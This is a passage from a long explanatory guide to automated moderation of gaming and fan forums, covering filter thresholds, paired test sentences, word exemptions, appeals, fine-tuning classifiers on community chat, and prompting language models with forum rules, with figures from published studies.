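Twitch, a live-streaming site used heavily by gamers, gives streamers an automatic filter called AutoMod. For each category of unwanted content, the streamer picks a level from no filtering to maximum filtering, and AutoMod shows the channel's moderators the messages it catches.

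Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, used private streams to send AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four collections of hateful and harmless text. With its four discrimination filters set to maximum, AutoMod caught only 22% of the hateful comments. The researchers then replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 of the hateful comments it had missed, and AutoMod caught all 110.

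They also tested harmless uses of 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs by having GPT-4o write educational or empowering statements around them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these statements at the middle level, called "some filtering", and 98.5% at maximum.

Some of those figures are alarming, and they suggest what could happen to fan talk, but they do not measure it. The statements contained no gaming slang, and the researchers picked the phrases because they were sensitive. AutoMod could do better on "kill the healer first", or worse on a channel where the streamer has also turned on the filters for profanity and hostility. A streamer can find out only by testing it on a sample of their own chat.

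The filter levels differed less than streamers might expect from their names. On one collection of indirectly worded hate, recall was 5.3% at the lowest active level and 6.4% at the highest, so switching from the lowest to the highest would have caught about one more hateful comment in a hundred.

### Test sets of paired sentences

A random sample shows how often a classifier is wrong, but it may include only two or three uses of a particular phrase. Paired sentences can test how the classifier handles that phrase. Each pair contains a harmless sentence and a hostile one that both use the phrase, so a classifier that relies on the phrase alone gets one of them wrong.

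*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) made this a standard way to test hate speech classifiers. The researchers reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff at organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short cases for 29 tests, each covering a different skill. Eighteen tests use hateful text and eleven use harmless contrasts, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants". Five trained annotators checked each case, and the ambiguous ones were dropped.

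Perspective flagged 98.6% of the plainest expressions of hatred. It correctly did not flag 95.4% of attacks on objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower. But it correctly classified only 15.6% of comments that quoted hate speech to condemn it, and 3.8% of comments that negated a hateful statement, for example by saying that no member of a group deserves to die.

Another commercial tool, SiftNinja, shows why a pair needs both its harmless and its hateful examples. It correctly passed every positive statement about a group, but only because it flagged little text of any kind. It caught just 7.9% of the plainest hatred.

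HateCheck dates from 2020, and the models have changed since, but *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found similar faults in five commercial moderation services, using five million queries. All five missed indirect hate speech and over-flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate. The researchers asked the providers to give customers better guidance on setting thresholds.

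A fan forum can't simply run HateCheck on its classifier. HateCheck covers attacks on protected groups, so it counts "I will hurt you" as not hateful, and it leaves out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extended the tests to ten languages, had to drop reclaimed slurs because most of those languages had no direct equivalent. Game and fan slang is likely to have the same problem, so members should write their own pairs, like these invented ones:

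| Harmless | Hostile |
|---|---|
| "We're going to kill you in the final" | "I'm going to find you and kill you after the final" |
| "That dribble was filthy" | "People like you are filthy" |
| "I'm so glad she poisoned him" | "I hope somebody poisons you" |
| "Our hooker was excellent today" | "You dress like a hooker" |

Moderators should record the scores as well as the flags. When both sentences in a pair are flagged, a different threshold could separate them only if the hostile one scores higher. Members can write twenty pairs in an evening and rerun them whenever the classifier changes. The results don't give an error rate for the forum, because hostile and harmless comments aren't equally common there.

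### Choosing a threshold

A game moderator told Liu and colleagues about repeatedly adjusting Needle's threshold. That moderator was judging the threshold by eye, but a labelled sample lets moderators compare thresholds with numbers. They group the labelled comments by score, scale up the counts, and work out how many comments each threshold would flag. The next table shows this calculation for the invented game forum, assuming that a moderator needs 30 seconds to review each flag.

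| Threshold | Abusive comments flagged | Abusive comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | Precision | Weekly review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 180 | 20 | 1,470 | 11% | 13.8 hours |
| 0.5 | 160 | 40 | 490 | 25% | 5.4 hours |
| 0.7 | 110 | 90 | 98 | 53% | 1.7 hours |
| 0.9 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 80% | 0.4 hours |

The differences between rows are more useful than the precision column. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 442 flags and catches 50 more abusive comments, so each extra catch takes about nine reviews, or four and a half minutes. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds 1,000 flags and catches only 20 more, which is 50 reviews or 25 minutes each. A small team might reasonably stop at 0.5. If the site removes flagged comments without review, the 490 wrongful removals a week at 0.5 would be hard to defend. A threshold of 0.9 looks better in that case, but it leaves four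 fifths of the abuse up.

Tools that are meant to be cautious can miss almost everything they should catch. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) reports that a model called Laya had 72.3% precision but only 6.1% recall on one hate speech test, which means it missed about 94% of the hate speech. A team that looked only at wrong flags would think the model performed well because it wouldn't see those misses.

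A site that sets a separate threshold for each community needs a separate sample from each, and a forum with ten flags a week would take months to collect enough to measure its precision. The site could at first pool samples from similar small forums, then check that none of them has an unusual error rate. In any forum, the moderators should choose the threshold on one half of the sample and measure the errors on the other half, because the threshold that performs best on a sample does so partly by chance.

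Sites can also let each reader choose a threshold. Jhaver, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media*, had 24 social media users try word filters, a toxicity switch and sliders on a simulated feed. Many avoided strict settings because they were afraid of missing relevant posts. Participants also found some of the controls unclear, and setting them up took effort. A personal threshold limits the damage from a false positive, since the comment disappears for only one reader. But when someone filters out abuse aimed at them, everyone else can still read it and join in.

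### When no threshold works

No threshold could separate the Dota 2 sneer "ez" from the harmless helicopter message if the classifier ranked them the wrong way round. Suppose a classifier gives these four invented comments the following scores:

- "You worthless idiot, quit the game": 0.85, abusive
- "Kill the healer first": 0.80, harmless
- "That dribble was filthy": 0.60, harmless
- "Girl on voice chat, so that's a loss": 0.10, abusive

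A threshold of 0.82 flags the first insult but misses the last one. Any threshold low enough to flag the last insult also flags both harmless comments.

The usual measure of how well a classifier ranks comments is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen abusive comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The four comments make four such pairs, and two are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.5, which is what random scores would give on average. Changing the threshold doesn't change the AUC. Moderators should calculate it separately for comments with risky vocabulary, because a forum full of easy comments like "thanks, that helped" can have a high AUC even if the classifier ranks comments about matches poorly.

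Real classifiers have the same limit. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts when a discussion needs a human facilitator. Its precision stayed low at nearly any threshold, while recall dropped quickly as the threshold rose. Yue limited seven language models to flagging only as many comments as the crowd did. Depending on the model, wrong flags were still between 3.3 and 5.1 times as common among comments that used at least four second-person words as among those that used none. The stricter cut-off reduced the number of errors, but most of them were still comments addressed to somebody.

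### Exempting words

Exempting a word changes how the comments that contain it are ranked, which moving the threshold can't do. Suppose "filthy" accounts for 120 of the game forum's 650 weekly flags, and labelling shows that 114 are praise and 6 are insults. If the forum stops flagging comments with that word, it saves an hour of review a week and raises precision from 25% to 29%, but misses 6 more abusive comments.

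Suppose "trash" accounts for 60 flags, half of them abusive. Exempting it saves half an hour but lets 30 abusive comments through, so recall drops from 80% to 65%. The forum should exempt "filthy" and keep flagging "trash", but it would not know that from the number of complaints about each word.

A narrower exemption lets less abuse through. If the forum replaces "filthy" with a neutral word and scores the comment again, "You filthy cheat, I hope you die" may still be flagged for its other words. Exempting the phrase "suicide squeeze" in a baseball forum is safer than exempting "suicide". Chess is more difficult because players need "black" and "white" in all sorts of sentences. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh labelled 1,000 flagged chess comments and found that 11.9% were hate speech, some of which a blanket exemption for those two words could have let through.

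Exemptions are riskier in tools that react mainly to particular words. Shukla and colleagues warn that a streamer who allows sensitive phrases in AutoMod could let abusive users get past the filter. Members may also work out which words are exempt, so moderators should label a new sample of comments containing each exempt word every few months.

### Review instead of removal

If the game forum sends its 650 flagged comments to a moderator instead of removing them, the classifier still wrongly flags 490 harmless comments, but the forum no longer removes them. The review takes 5.4 hours of work a week. The forum must also decide whether a comment stays visible while it waits for review. Hiding it delays harmless match talk, while showing it leaves any abuse up until it is reviewed.

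The workload can become unmanageable when abuse is rare. World Athletics needed 42 reviews for each abusive post it found in Paris. At 30 seconds per review, that would be about 21 minutes per abusive post and 284 hours in total. At the 2026 World Cup, it took two reviews, or about a minute, to find one. Twenty-one minutes per post may be well worth it to protect athletes from racist and sexual abuse, but a volunteer team would struggle to sustain that workload.

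Tools that catch many toxic comments but often flag comments wrongly are better suited to supporting human review. *MoMoE* (2025) describes a set of moderation models with higher recall than precision, and recommends using the version with the highest recall to sort comments before human review rather than to make automatic decisions.

A forum can also combine automatic removal with human review, removing comments with very high scores and reviewing those with middling scores. In the invented forum, automatic removal above 0.9 would save 50 reviews, or 25 minutes, a week, which is too little to justify wrongly removing 10 comments. More people would be tempted to use it on a forum a hundred times the size, where it would save about 42 hours a week but wrongly remove 1,000 comments.

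FIFA uses both methods. In July 2026, FIFA (2026) announced that its staff had reviewed more than half a million messages detected by AI during the World Cup, and that its service had removed more than 7 million potentially harmful posts and comments. The reviewers' decisions give a precision for the first group. The announcement reports no human review of the second group, which is more than ten times as large.

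### Appeals

Appeals let members correct mistakes that moderators never see. York and McSherry's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026) notes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called six years earlier for automated moderation to be transparent and easy to appeal. Members can't appeal a removal they don't know about, so the forum has to tell them what it removed and under which rule.

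Suppose the game forum removes all 650 flagged comments automatically, and one writer in ten appeals, whether or not their comment was abusive. Moderators would get about 65 appeals a week. At two minutes each, these would take just over two hours, less than half the time needed to review every flag. If moderators judged every appeal correctly, they would restore 49 harmless comments, but the other 441 would stay removed.

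Those 49 restored comments undercount the filter's mistakes. A forum that reported 49 errors among 650 removals would claim an error rate of 7.5%, when the real one is 75%. The share of appeals that succeed is also 75%, but it matches the real error rate only because harmless and abusive members are equally likely to appeal in this example. In practice, newcomers might assume that the filter was right and leave, while a persistent troublemaker appeals every removal.

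Moderators can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of the removals that nobody appealed. Reviewing fifty a week would take 25 minutes. They can restore any harmless comments they find straight away, and use both these and the successful appeals as sources of new sentences for the paired test set.

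## Training a model on a community's own language and context

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a community's own comments, can teach a classifier what a phrase means in that community. A new threshold or a list of exempt words cannot. Researchers have tried fine-tuning on game chat, Reddit forums and Twitch channels, and most of the resulting models catch much more abuse. Whether such a model also flags fewer harmless comments depends on its labels, the context it receives and the threshold.

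### A Doctor Who card game on Discord

Doctor Who: Worlds Apart is an online trading card game based on the BBC science fiction series. Its players own their cards as blockchain tokens and talk on Discord, where about 1,100 of them were active in 2023. OpenAI's moderation model did badly there. *Can AI Moderate Online Communities?* (Axelsen, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model classified "this character will exterminate that character" as violence. "Exterminate" is the battle cry of the Daleks, the show's best-known villains. The model also classified "burning tokens" as violence, though the phrase means taking tokens permanently out of circulation. It did not flag any spam.

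The researchers therefore trained a GPT model of their own. A longer account of the project, by Axelsen, Axelsen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Culture in Blockchain Gaming*, describes several rounds:

1. They trained the model on a public collection of toxic and harmless comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions. It fitted that collection too closely to be useful elsewhere.
2. They added messages that the game's moderators had deleted. These survived only as images, so software had to read the text out of the pictures. The model still overreacted to certain keywords.
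3. They reduced the number of labels, which helped, but the model still didn't understand the community's language.
4. They replaced the harmless training messages with ordinary chat from the game's own Discord. This greatly reduced the number of false positives.

The fourth round probably worked because it supplied what the public collection lacked: harmless messages that contain words like "exterminate".

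The final test used 383 messages that the model had not seen: 106 toxic, 9 spam and 268 harmless. For toxic messages, precision was 95% and recall 99%. The model flagged about 5 of the 268 harmless messages, a false positive rate of roughly 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 4%.

Axelsen and colleagues report fewer than 2 wrong flags in 100, but the model's precision of 95% means about 5 in 100 are wrong. That precision also depends on the test set, in which more than a quarter of the messages were toxic. The researchers noted little bad behaviour in the real community. If 2% of the community's messages were toxic, and the model's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, about half of the model's flags would be wrong.

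After the fourth round, all the harmless training messages came from Discord, while many of the toxic ones came from the public collection. A model could do well on such data partly by telling the two sources apart. This is hard to rule out because the description of the test doesn't give the source of the 106 toxic messages. The researchers also tried the approach on chat from a second game, based on the series Thunderbirds, and report similar moderation results, but without figures.

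### The procedure

Putting the Discord study together with later work gives a procedure that a moderation team with some technical help can follow:

1. Collect several months of comments that moderators removed and comments that they left up, with their threads.
2. Have community members relabel a sample, because moderators make mistakes and remove comments for many reasons besides abuse.
3. Fine-tune an existing model on the relabelled comments.
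4. Give the model any context that members needed to label the comments, such as earlier messages.
5. Test it on comments posted after the last training comment.
6. Retrain it when the community's language changes.

A forum that already reviews its flags has much of the training data it needs. In the invented game forum, moderators who check all 650 weekly flags collect 160 abusive comments and 490 harmless ones that the old classifier wrongly flagged. After ten weeks, they have 1,600 abusive comments and 4,900 harmless ones. The harmless comments are especially valuable for training, as the Discord study suggests, because they contain the wording that caused the errors. But the flagged comments include none of the abuse that the old classifier missed, so the forum should add member reports and a random sample of unflagged comments.

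### Learning from moderators' decisions

The largest test of this approach on Reddit, *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), covers 15 popular forums, including r/nba and r/movies. The researchers collected 10,000 comments from each forum, half of which moderators had removed. They fine-tuned a separate small language model for each forum on 8,000 of the comments and tested it on the other 2,000. Each model received the comment, the one before it in the thread and the forum's rules.

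Retraining every weight in a model with billions of them takes expensive hardware, so Zhan and colleagues used a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each large table of weights, W, unchanged and adds a correction, BA, the product of two narrow tables. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have only about 131,000 with the setting they chose.

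The best of the three small models, Mistral NeMo, agreed with the moderators' decisions 77.9% of the time. GPT-4o, a much larger model that was given the rules but not fine-tuned, agreed 65.8% of the time. The fine-tuned model did better mainly because it caught more of the comments that moderators had removed. The last two columns below are estimates based on the published accuracy and recall. The precision column assumes a forum where moderators remove 5% of comments.

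| | Accuracy | Recall | Approved comments flagged | Precision at 5% removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fine-tuned Mistral NeMo** | 78% | 78% | 22% | 16% |
| **GPT-4o with the rules** | 66% | 45% | 13% | 15% |

At these settings, the fine-tuned model would more often flag a member whose comments break no rules. But it was better than GPT-4o at ranking comments. On r/changemyview and r/AskReddit, where the researchers also tested more realistic removal rates, its average AUC was about 0.79, compared with about 0.70 for GPT-4o. A forum could therefore raise the fine-tuned model's threshold, which should let it flag fewer approved comments while still catching a useful share of the rest.

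Some of the model's apparent errors were probably the moderators' own. On r/changemyview, a debating forum, members award a "delta" to someone who changes their mind, and the rules forbid misuse of the symbol. The model flagged several comments that contained little more than a delta. Moderators had left these up but had removed nearly identical ones in the training data, so Zhan and colleagues agreed with the model's flags. They also found real errors, such as a model flagging "Very succinctly stated", which they took to be a joking reply to a comment of more than 300 words. The small models were especially likely to flag short comments, which could be a problem in live match threads.

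#### When moderators are wrong or biased

A model trained on moderators' removals learns to copy their decisions, including their prejudices. If they removed swearing by women more readily than swearing by men, the model could learn to flag the topics and phrases that women in the forum use. Testing it on the same moderators' later decisions would not reveal the problem, because a biased model would score well by matching biased decisions. The harmless comments about "mod" that Kim and colleagues' forum models would have removed may be a mild example of this. Zhan and colleagues also warn that moderators could deliberately train a model to target particular users or groups.

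Relabelling helps only if the relabellers did not make the original decisions. They should be as mixed a group as the one that reviews borderline flags, and should work without seeing usernames or the moderators' decisions. The forum can then compare false positive rates for different kinds of comment. Tests of Ubisoft's game-chat classifier with words like "muslim" and "trans" showed that training on local language does not remove identity bias by itself.

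Records of player reports need even more care. In a week of play in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II, moderators reviewed about 14% of reports and acted on about 8% of those they reviewed, according to Kocielnik, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in moderating disruptive player behavior in online competitive action games*. That is about 11 actions per 1,000 reports. The other 862 or so reports received no review. If 8% of them were also justified, a training set that counted "no action" as harmless would mislabel about 69 cases of disruptive behaviour, six times as many as it labelled correctly. (The reports also cover cheating and offensive usernames, so the share for chat alone could be different.)

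### Adding the conversation and the speakers

"Nice job, team" can be sincere or sarcastic, depending on what just happened. ToxBuster, Ubisoft's classifier for game chat, tries to resolve such cases by reading the earlier chat and keeping track of who wrote it. Yang and colleagues built it on BERT, an older and fairly small transformer. It handles each new line as follows:

1. It places the earlier chat lines before the new one, with a marker between lines.
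2. If the text exceeds 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), it drops the oldest lines first.
3. It tags every token with the player who wrote it, that player's team, and whether the line went to the team or to everyone. The writer of the new line is always player 0 on team 0. Teammates get the next numbers, starting with whoever wrote most recently, and opponents follow.
4. It turns the token, its position and the three tags into five lists of numbers and adds them together.
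5. It assigns each token in the new line to one of nine classes, such as threats, insults, spam or non-toxic.

The numbering is relative, so the model can learn patterns such as a reply to an opponent who has just spoken, without using the players' identities.

#### Results in two Ubisoft games

Yang and colleagues compared ToxBuster with Perspective and with CleanSpeak, a paid filter based on keywords and text patterns. Their headline recall figures for ToxBuster were 84% in Rainbow Six Siege and 86% in For Honor, against 24% and 38% for Perspective. These figures are not directly comparable, because Perspective's count only toxic lines while ToxBuster's are averages over all nine classes. Most of the text is non-toxic, so recognising harmless chat raises ToxBuster's averages.

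ToxBuster's results for the non-toxic class allow a fairer comparison. The estimates below treat all eight toxic classes as one and assume that each class's share of words is similar to its share of lines.

| | Precision | Recall | Harmless text flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rainbow Six Siege** | | | |
| CleanSpeak | 67% | 29% | 7% |
| Perspective | 75% | 24% | 4% |
| ToxBuster (all estimates) | 81% | 74% | 8% |
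| **For Honor** | | | |
| CleanSpeak | 66% | 39% | 5% |
| Perspective | 73% | 38% | 4% |
| ToxBuster (all estimates) | 78% | 72% | 6% |

Perspective's bigger problem in these games was missing abuse, and ToxBuster caught much of what it missed. At this setting, ToxBuster did not lower the false positive rate, and it seems to have flagged a somewhat larger share of harmless text than Perspective did. Its precision was still higher because it caught so much more abuse.

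The researchers also read 100 of ToxBuster's false positives, and only 25 were clearly harmless. Another 42 contained sexual remarks unrelated to the game that bordered on harassment, 21 mentioned racial groups in debatable ways, and 12 used racial terms that seemed toxic in context. If the sample is typical, most of the model's wrong flags came from disputed labels, and clear misreadings of game talk affected about 2% of harmless text. Of 100 toxic lines ToxBuster missed, 65 contained misspellings.

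A stricter threshold cuts wrong flags but loses most of the gain in recall. At a precision of 90% in Rainbow Six Siege, ToxBuster caught 67% of spam, 14% of hate and harassment, and only about 1% of insults. A studio could safely automate some spam removal at that setting but would need human reviewers for nearly all insults.

#### Which context helps

Without context, ToxBuster's F1 in Rainbow Six Siege was 77%. Adding chat history raised it to about 82%, and adding speaker tags raised it to 83%. The gain in For Honor was smaller, from 82% to 85%. On Dota 2 chat and news comments, context made almost no difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that the labels may be the reason, since the people who labelled the news comments had not considered the surrounding thread. A forum that plans to give its model the thread should therefore show it to annotators too.

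Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested context with far fewer labels in *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Multiplayer Games*. They used chat from Dota 2 and Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III, and counted swearing as toxic only if a player aimed it at somebody. An annotator read each match in order and noted which messages were toxic only because of what came before. These made up half of the toxic messages in Dota 2 and 89% in Call of Duty, although the Call of Duty sample left out matches with little chat.

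The researchers first trained a small model on millions of unlabelled chat messages by hiding some words and having the model guess them. This step, called domain-adaptive pretraining, teaches the model slang and abbreviations without labels. In the version below, markers in the text also showed which player had sent each message. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled matches from each game and tested it on another 100.

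They report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless messages that the model does not flag. The false positive rate is therefore 1 + recall − 2 × balanced accuracy, which gives the estimates in the last column.

| Earlier messages the model reads | Pretraining on game chat | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dota 2, all players'** | No | 11% | 53% | 23% |
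| | Yes | 23% | 59% | 9% |
| **Dota 2, only the sender's** | No | 15% | 58% | 16% |
| | Yes | 17% | 71% | 17% |
| **Call of Duty, all players'** | No | 30% | 58% | 14% |
| | Yes | 37% | 52% | 8% |
| **Call of Duty, only the sender's** | No | 27% | 64% | 18% |
| | Yes | 38% | 59% | 9% |

Pretraining on game chat cut the false positive rate by at least 40% in three of the four comparisons. This is some of the best evidence that learning a community's vocabulary reduces false positives, and the pretraining needs only unlabelled messages, which most communities have in abundance. The reduction is easy to miss in the paper's own measure, balanced accuracy. For Call of Duty, using only the sender's messages, balanced accuracy rose by just 0.02, from 0.73 to 0.75, while the false positive rate halved.

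Schurger-Foy and colleagues conclude that more context is not always better, because the models that read only the sender's earlier messages had the highest balanced accuracy. They think 100 matches were too few for a model to learn how different players' messages relate. After pretraining, however, the Dota 2 model that read everyone's messages caught less abuse than the sender-only model but wrongly flagged about half as many harmless messages. A community that cares most about false positives could reasonably choose the model with more context.

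None of these models is ready to remove messages by itself, since even the most precise was wrong in 62% of its flags. The researchers also didn't have the Call of Duty players' voice chat, so part of the conversation was missing.

The researchers also tested whether a player's record alone could predict if their current message was toxic. The record was the average of the model's predictions for the player's messages from other matches that week. Balanced accuracy reached 74%. The record could be useful as evidence for human reviewers, but basing automatic removal on it is risky because the model's predictions are unconfirmed.

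#### Emotes on Twitch

On Twitch, much of the context is in emotes, small pictures that viewers add to a message by typing their names. Some, called global emotes, are available everywhere, and others belong to a single channel. *ToxiTwitch* reports that Llama 3, a general language model, correctly described 93 of 100 global emotes, but only 23% of the emotes from LolTyler1's gaming channel and 20% of those from HasanAbi's political one.

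The system in that study finds the three global emotes that viewers use most similarly to each channel emote. It adds their names to the message, uses Llama to turn the expanded message into a list of numbers, and trains a simple classifier on those numbers. In LolTyler1's chat, adding the emote names raised precision from 61% to 70% and recall from 80% to 87%. In HasanAbi's chat, it raised precision from 64% to 74% and recall from 79% to 86%.

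Precision fell to 63% for HasanAbi and 61% for LolTyler1 when the researchers tried the system on chat from other days, but it was still better than Detoxify's 45% and 38% on the same messages. The reported recall of 87% and 88% probably overstates recall in ordinary use, because half of the test messages were ones the system had already flagged. If it normally flags 10% of HasanAbi's chat, for example, the same results would imply a recall of about 43%.

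A general model can do much worse on this material. The study's first samples consisted entirely of emote-heavy messages that a classifier trained on machine-written hate speech had flagged. Only about 8% of HasanAbi's messages and 23% of LolTyler1's in these samples were toxic.

### Testing on messages the model has not seen

A model can score well in development and much worse afterwards. In 2026, 35 teams competed to classify chat from the game World of Tanks into six categories: non-toxic, insults, other offensive language, hate and harassment, threats, and extremism. The organisers supplied about 43,000 labelled messages for training and about 5,400 for validation, which teams could use to compare models. They then ranked the teams on another 5,375 messages by macro-F1, which weights the six categories equally.

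The fourth-placed system, described in *PSK@EEUCA 2026* (Pulipaka, 2026), used Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion weights. Pulipaka fine-tuned it on the competition's messages and on machine-written paraphrases of the rarer kinds of abuse. Several other models Pulipaka tried scored higher in validation but lower in the test.

| Model | Validation macro-F1 | Test macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
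| Model trained on Dota 2 chat first | 0.68 | about 0.55 |
| Gemma, in two stages (toxic or not, then which kind) | 0.67 | about 0.47 |
| Gemma, larger version | 0.66 | about 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1, no paraphrases | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1, 5% paraphrases | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Pulipaka calls this a "validation trap" and suspects that annotators labelled the two sets somewhat differently. Chance may also have had a large effect. The test set contained only 3 extremist messages and 8 threats, yet these two categories made up a third of the score. The fourth-placed system recognised all three extremist messages, but missing one would have lowered its score by about 0.03, more than the 0.02 gap to third place. With other shares of paraphrases between 2% and 15%, the test score varied irregularly between 0.46 and 0.59, which also suggests a noisy measure.

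A macro-F1 of 0.62 sounds poor, but much of the trouble came from telling kinds of abuse apart. For moderators who only want to know whether a message needs attention, the published results imply the following:

- The system flagged about 330 of the 4,351 harmless messages, or 7.6%.
- It caught about 84% of the 1,024 toxic ones, though it often put them in the wrong category.
- About 28% of its flags were wrong.

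Gaming slang was still among the common causes of error, despite nearly 43,000 training messages from the same game.

Conflicting labels limit what any model can achieve here. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (Guragain, Estecha Garitagoitia and colleagues, 2026), which describes the third-placed system, reports that 340 distinct messages in the training data had conflicting labels, affecting 17.3% of all examples. Annotators labelled "wtf" offensive in 77% of its 208 appearances and harmless in most of the others. They may have been right each time, since a player can type it after a bad shot or a teammate's mistake, but a model that reads only "wtf" can't distinguish the two cases.

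The third-placed system tries to work out whom a message targets. It uses two fine-tuned models, and when they disagree, as they do on about 6% of messages, a set of rules decides. Among other things, the rules check whether "you", "I" or the name of a tank or map location appears near the hostile word, so the system can classify "kill that Tiger" as advice about a tank and "kill yourself" as a threat. The rules helped with rare, serious abuse, raising macro-F1 from 0.60 to 0.64, but accuracy rose only from 90.59% to 90.62%, a difference of about two messages in the whole test.

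Guragain and colleagues also tested Detoxify's underlying model, which got a macro-F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.54 for an ordinary BERT. They conclude that training on general toxicity data harms performance on game chat. However, they retrained all of BERT but only a small layer added on top of the toxicity model, so the comparison was uneven. The result shows that a general toxicity model needs more than a new final layer, but not how well it would do after full fine-tuning.

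A forum can avoid some of these problems in its own test. Splitting the comments by date prevents replies from the same thread from appearing in both the training and test data, and shows how the model handles new topics. The forum should also calculate the error rate with each distinct message counted once, because a model that has memorised a common message such as "gg" gets credit every time it appears. Exact duplicates made up 40% of the World of Tanks training messages, and "gg" alone appeared 2,703 times.

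#### When the test contains almost no abuse

In *Hate Speech Detection on Social Media*, Keehnen, Kumova Metin and colleagues collected 10,826 posts connected to the 2024 European football championship from the social network Bluesky and found only five clear cases of hate speech. They trained their classifier on a collection of 36 hate speech datasets, which they tried cleaning in two ways.

| Training data | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
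|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 of 5 | 131 |
| Non-English text removed | 2 of 5 | 104 |
| Usernames, links, emojis and similar clutter removed | 3 of 5 | 249 |

Removing text in other languages cut wrong flags by a fifth without making the classifier miss more hate speech, but five hateful posts are too few to compare recall. Precision was between 1% and 2% in every version. The researchers consider the wrong flags acceptable because a person can check them. Reviewing 250 posts from a month-long tournament is manageable.

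None of the three versions was trained on sports posts, so the study doesn't show what effect training on fans' language would have. Keehnen and colleagues could not easily have tested this, because five examples are too few to teach a model what abuse looks like. However, they could have added the thousands of harmless football posts to the training data, as the Discord researchers did with ordinary game chat.

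### Borrowing a model from another community

A small forum may collect only a few dozen abusive comments a year. One solution is to start with a model from a similar community. The best evidence that this can work comes from the two Ubisoft games. Yang and colleagues took a version of ToxBuster trained only on Rainbow Six Siege and tested it on For Honor. It did about as well as a version trained on 25,000 lines of For Honor chat, and clearly better than one trained on 691 lines. Further training on For Honor improved it only slightly. The two games play very differently, but they share a publisher, label definitions and an annotation method, which probably made the transfer easier.

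Other transfers worked less well, including the World of Tanks model that was first trained on Dota 2 chat. ToxBuster scored 78% on Dota 2 chat after training on Rainbow Six Siege, compared with 85% after training on Dota 2 itself. A version trained on For Honor scored only 42% on news comments. Since 92% of those comments were harmless, it must have wrongly flagged a large share of them. Training on game chat had left it poorly suited to longer, calmer text, and a fan forum that uses a model trained on chat from a fast shooting game could have the same problem.

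It is hard to predict which forum's model will work well on another forum. Zhan and colleagues tested each of their forum models on the other forums. For r/movies, two of the best borrowed models came from r/nba and r/aww, a forum for cute animal pictures, and both reached 80% accuracy. For r/askscience, the best came from r/science and r/history, and they reached only 65%. Similar size did not predict how well a model would transfer, and similar descriptions or rules predicted it in only a few cases. A forum should therefore test several borrowed models on a few hundred of its own labelled comments instead of choosing one by topic.

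*MoMoE* combines seven models, each trained on a different Reddit forum, such as r/Games or r/anime. It estimates which of those forums a new comment most resembles and combines the votes of the corresponding models. On 30 forums that none of these models had trained on, the best version had an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a single model trained on all seven forums, 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.38 for Detoxify. Detoxify scored low partly because the task was to predict which comments moderators had removed, and they removed many for reasons other than toxicity.

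The scores seem to be F1 for removed comments in a test set that was half removals. If so, a program that removed every comment would have scored 0.67, and 0.72 is only a modest improvement. Among the versions built on Llama, scores ranged from 0.45 on r/hillaryclinton to 0.78 on r/Overwatch, a game forum, though these two versions chose which models to consult in different ways. A second kind of expert, which specialises in a type of rule violation such as incivility or spam, varied less, from 0.58 to 0.69. Moderators of a small forum unlike any of the seven donors might prefer this second kind, but only to suggest comments for human review.

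### Retraining as slang changes

The Reddit data behind Zhan and colleagues' models and *MoMoE* dates from 2016 and 2017, so a model trained on it would have no information about the players, games and jokes that have appeared since. Emotes change meaning too, so the links between channel and global emotes in *ToxiTwitch* need regular updates. The *ToxiTwitch* study avoided this problem by using chat from the same period as the data behind those links.

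It is less clear how quickly a model goes out of date. Yang and colleagues argue that age matters. They point out that ToxBuster scored 90% on news comments from 2018 when trained on Dota 2 chat from 2017, but did much worse when trained on newer games. But a program that flagged nothing would have done about as well on those comments, so the Dota 2 version may simply have flagged very little.

A forum can measure the decline by labelling a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged comments every few months, and after any event that brings in new vocabulary, such as a game update or a new season of a show. If the false positive rate has risen, the harmless comments that were wrongly flagged are the first examples to add to the training data. If the vocabulary has changed but labels are scarce, the forum can start by repeating the pretraining on recent chat, which needs no new labels.

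Once the model is in use, its own decisions enter the log that the forum would use for retraining. A comment that the model removed and nobody reviewed looks the same in the log as one that a moderator removed. Training on both would teach the next version to repeat the first version's mistakes, so the forum should record who or what made each decision and train only on comments that a person has checked. It should also keep the old model until the new one has done better on the same recent comments, because even a professional developer's update can make a model worse for a particular use. Zhan and colleagues compared the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o and found that average precision rose from 74% to 76%, but recall fell from 56% to 45%.

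## Giving a language model the community's rules and vocabulary

A community can send a large language model its rules and slang as text along with each comment, instead of fine-tuning a model. Moderators can change that text in a minute, so editing it is often the quickest way to correct a misreading of a phrase such as "burning tokens". How well this works depends on the model, the wording of the rules and any examples that moderators add.

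### How a model judges a comment from instructions

A moderation program typically handles each comment as follows:

1. It builds one text, called a prompt, from the task, the rules, any glossary, earlier messages and the comment.
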